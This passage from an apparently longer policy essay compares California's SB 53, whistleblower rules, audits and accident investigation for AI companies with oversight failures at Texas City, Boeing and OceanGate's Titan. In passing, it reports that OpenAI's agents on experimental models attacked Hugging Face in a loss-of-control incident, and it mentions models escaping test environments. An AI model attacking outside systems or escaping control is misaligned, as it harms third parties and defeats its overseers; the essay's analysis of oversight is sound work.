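SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks. This is an improvement, because outsiders could not read Amoco's ban on vent stacks.

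A company must publish the summary only when it releases a model to others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on experimental models, for which the law requires no public summary. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, but these summaries are confidential too.

### The Midas Project's claim against OpenAI

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used a framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to accuse the company of breaking the law, SB 53, at least three times. In the framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then released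 a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explained how its existing practices met the law. Under the older policy it gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical", so it was hardly hiding that danger. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no category for loss of control, which had just occurred in the attack on Hugging Face. The omission is therefore more than a formality, although a court might accept that OpenAI could assess a tier without publishing it.

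California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. California sued OpenAI two months after the Midas Project's claim, but the title page of the suit cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The suit therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke that law.

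The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". It is nearly impossible to catch a company that promises only to assess risks appropriately, so accusations under SB 53 may fall mostly on the developers with the most specific policies, which critics can check. Citations had a similar bias because they depended on where inspectors looked.

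### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers only if they are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

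The older cases suggest that the people excluded from this protection matter. Contractors described specific hazards at Texas City that other plants did not have. Ed Pierson managed production at Boeing, and Erika Cheung ran tests in a laboratory. None of them was employed mainly to prevent catastrophes. At an AI company, an engineer who maintains the test environments might be the first to notice a model escaping, but would not clearly be protected. Other Californian laws protect employees more broadly when they report crimes or breaches of regulations, but many dangerous decisions at AI companies break no law or regulation.

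The protection is also limited to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover conversations with a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees in similar jobs have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

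### Inspectors and auditors

No American agency inspects AI companies on a regular schedule. The European Commission comes closest to being an inspector. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. This will produce a public record only if the Commission uses these powers and publishes its findings. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It will also create a state office to oversee the companies.

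A draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, according to a state Assembly committee, which wanted to give the new profession of AI auditor time to grow. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois has an audit law, and a nonbinding accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor.

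In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An expert who is there every week could see far more than the inspectors who visited the Deepwater Horizon for two hours or less. But a company that invites an evaluator can usually end the arrangement. Boeing paid the employees who certified its aircraft for the FAA, and it removed one who insisted on stricter tests. Embedded evaluators will help outsiders only if they can publish without the company's approval and the company must publicly explain any dismissal.

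Auditors and inspectors also need standards to check against. An inspector at Texas City could have asked for the missing study of the tower's relief valves, because a federal rule required one. SB 53 requires AI developers to describe how they apply national and international standards, but engineers have yet to agree on what a safe test environment must contain or how much monitoring is enough. Until they do, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own policy but not that the policy was adequate.

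### Investigating AI accidents

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board took two years to report on Texas City and six to report on Deepwater Horizon. METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face attack far faster, but they worked at OpenAI's invitation, whereas the Board could issue subpoenas.

California's attorney general can also issue subpoenas, and he served one on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state says it received only publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The attorney general said the same month that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

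A prosecutor is a poor substitute for an accident investigator, because a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to disclose as little as it can. For accidents at sea, federal law deals with this problem by barring the use of Coast Guard accident reports as evidence in civil suits, so the Coast Guard can look for causes without its report being used to decide who is liable. AI has no equivalent agency, so outsiders must rely on investigators the company invited or on lawyers opposing it in court.

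### OceanGate's uncertified submersible

OceanGate, a small private company in Washington state, shows how little outsiders can learn about a firm that avoids inspection. It charged passengers $250,000 each to visit the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, according to *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* (Bahgat, 2025). On June 18, 2023, Titan's carbon-fibre hull gave way more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that no authority had registered, certified or inspected the vessel.

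Five years earlier, in January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations gave managers a list of 26 components that needed attention and argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him five days later. He complained to OSHA in February, but the investigator had a backlog and never began the inquiry. An email about the complaint did not reach the Coast Guard official it was meant for. OceanGate then sued him, alleging that he had given OSHA confidential information, and he withdrew the complaint in December. The Coast Guard's investigators called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

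More than 20 submersible industry professionals also signed a letter urging OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, to follow established safety practices. Rush received a draft, but his customers did not. In 2019 a pilot found a crack in Titan's first hull, and OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled that summer's expedition because a support ship had withdrawn. It later built a second hull and tested it in 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking people nearly four kilometres down. OceanGate included the first hull's 49 dives in Titan's total, so the dive it numbered 88 was only the second hull's 39th.

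Passengers could still have asked for a certificate from a classification society, an organisation that checks vessels against engineering rules, and learned that Titan had none. The missing certificate was a better warning sign than most of those at BP or Boeing. It predated the accident, concerned the strength of the hull and set Titan apart from an industry whose established practices the Coast Guard credited with a strong safety record.

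Titan's lack of a certificate was informative only because reputable operators had one. No AI company can show a comparable certificate, so outsiders cannot use its absence to judge which company is more dangerous. Customers who distrusted Titan could also avoid the risk by staying on land, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

Weak rules made OceanGate's approach easier. The Coast Guard had not updated its main guidance on submersibles since 1993, had no dedicated experts on them, and had little authority over a vessel diving in international waters. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, called his passengers "mission specialists" to avoid the rules on carrying paying customers. AI companies have not needed to avoid rules this way, because few apply to what they do before releasing a model.

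### The older signs and their AI counterparts

The table compares the kinds of evidence available in the older industries with what outsiders could find about AI companies in December 2026. "Partial" means a counterpart exists but is voluntary, confidential, untested or limited to some companies.

| Sign in the older industries | Counterpart at AI companies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Published accounts and financial targets | Anthropic's prospectus; OpenAI is still private | Partial |
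| Earlier accidents of the same kind | Break-ins disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Present |
| Warnings from employees | Resignations, public letters and disputed dismissals; narrow legal protection | Present |
| Routine inspection | The European Commission's new powers; promised embedded evaluators | Partial |
| Citations against named companies | Untested accusations by California and the Midas Project; no public register of violations | Absent |
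| Independent accident investigators | METR and Redwood Research, by OpenAI's invitation | Partial |
| Standard incident counts | OpenAI's figure of over 80, without details; California's anonymised summary due from 2027 | Partial |
| A measure of exposure, such as hours worked or flights | No agreed measure | Absent |
| Agreed engineering rules | Each company's own safety framework | Absent |
| A published price for disaster insurance | No published price for cover against the worst accidents | Absent |
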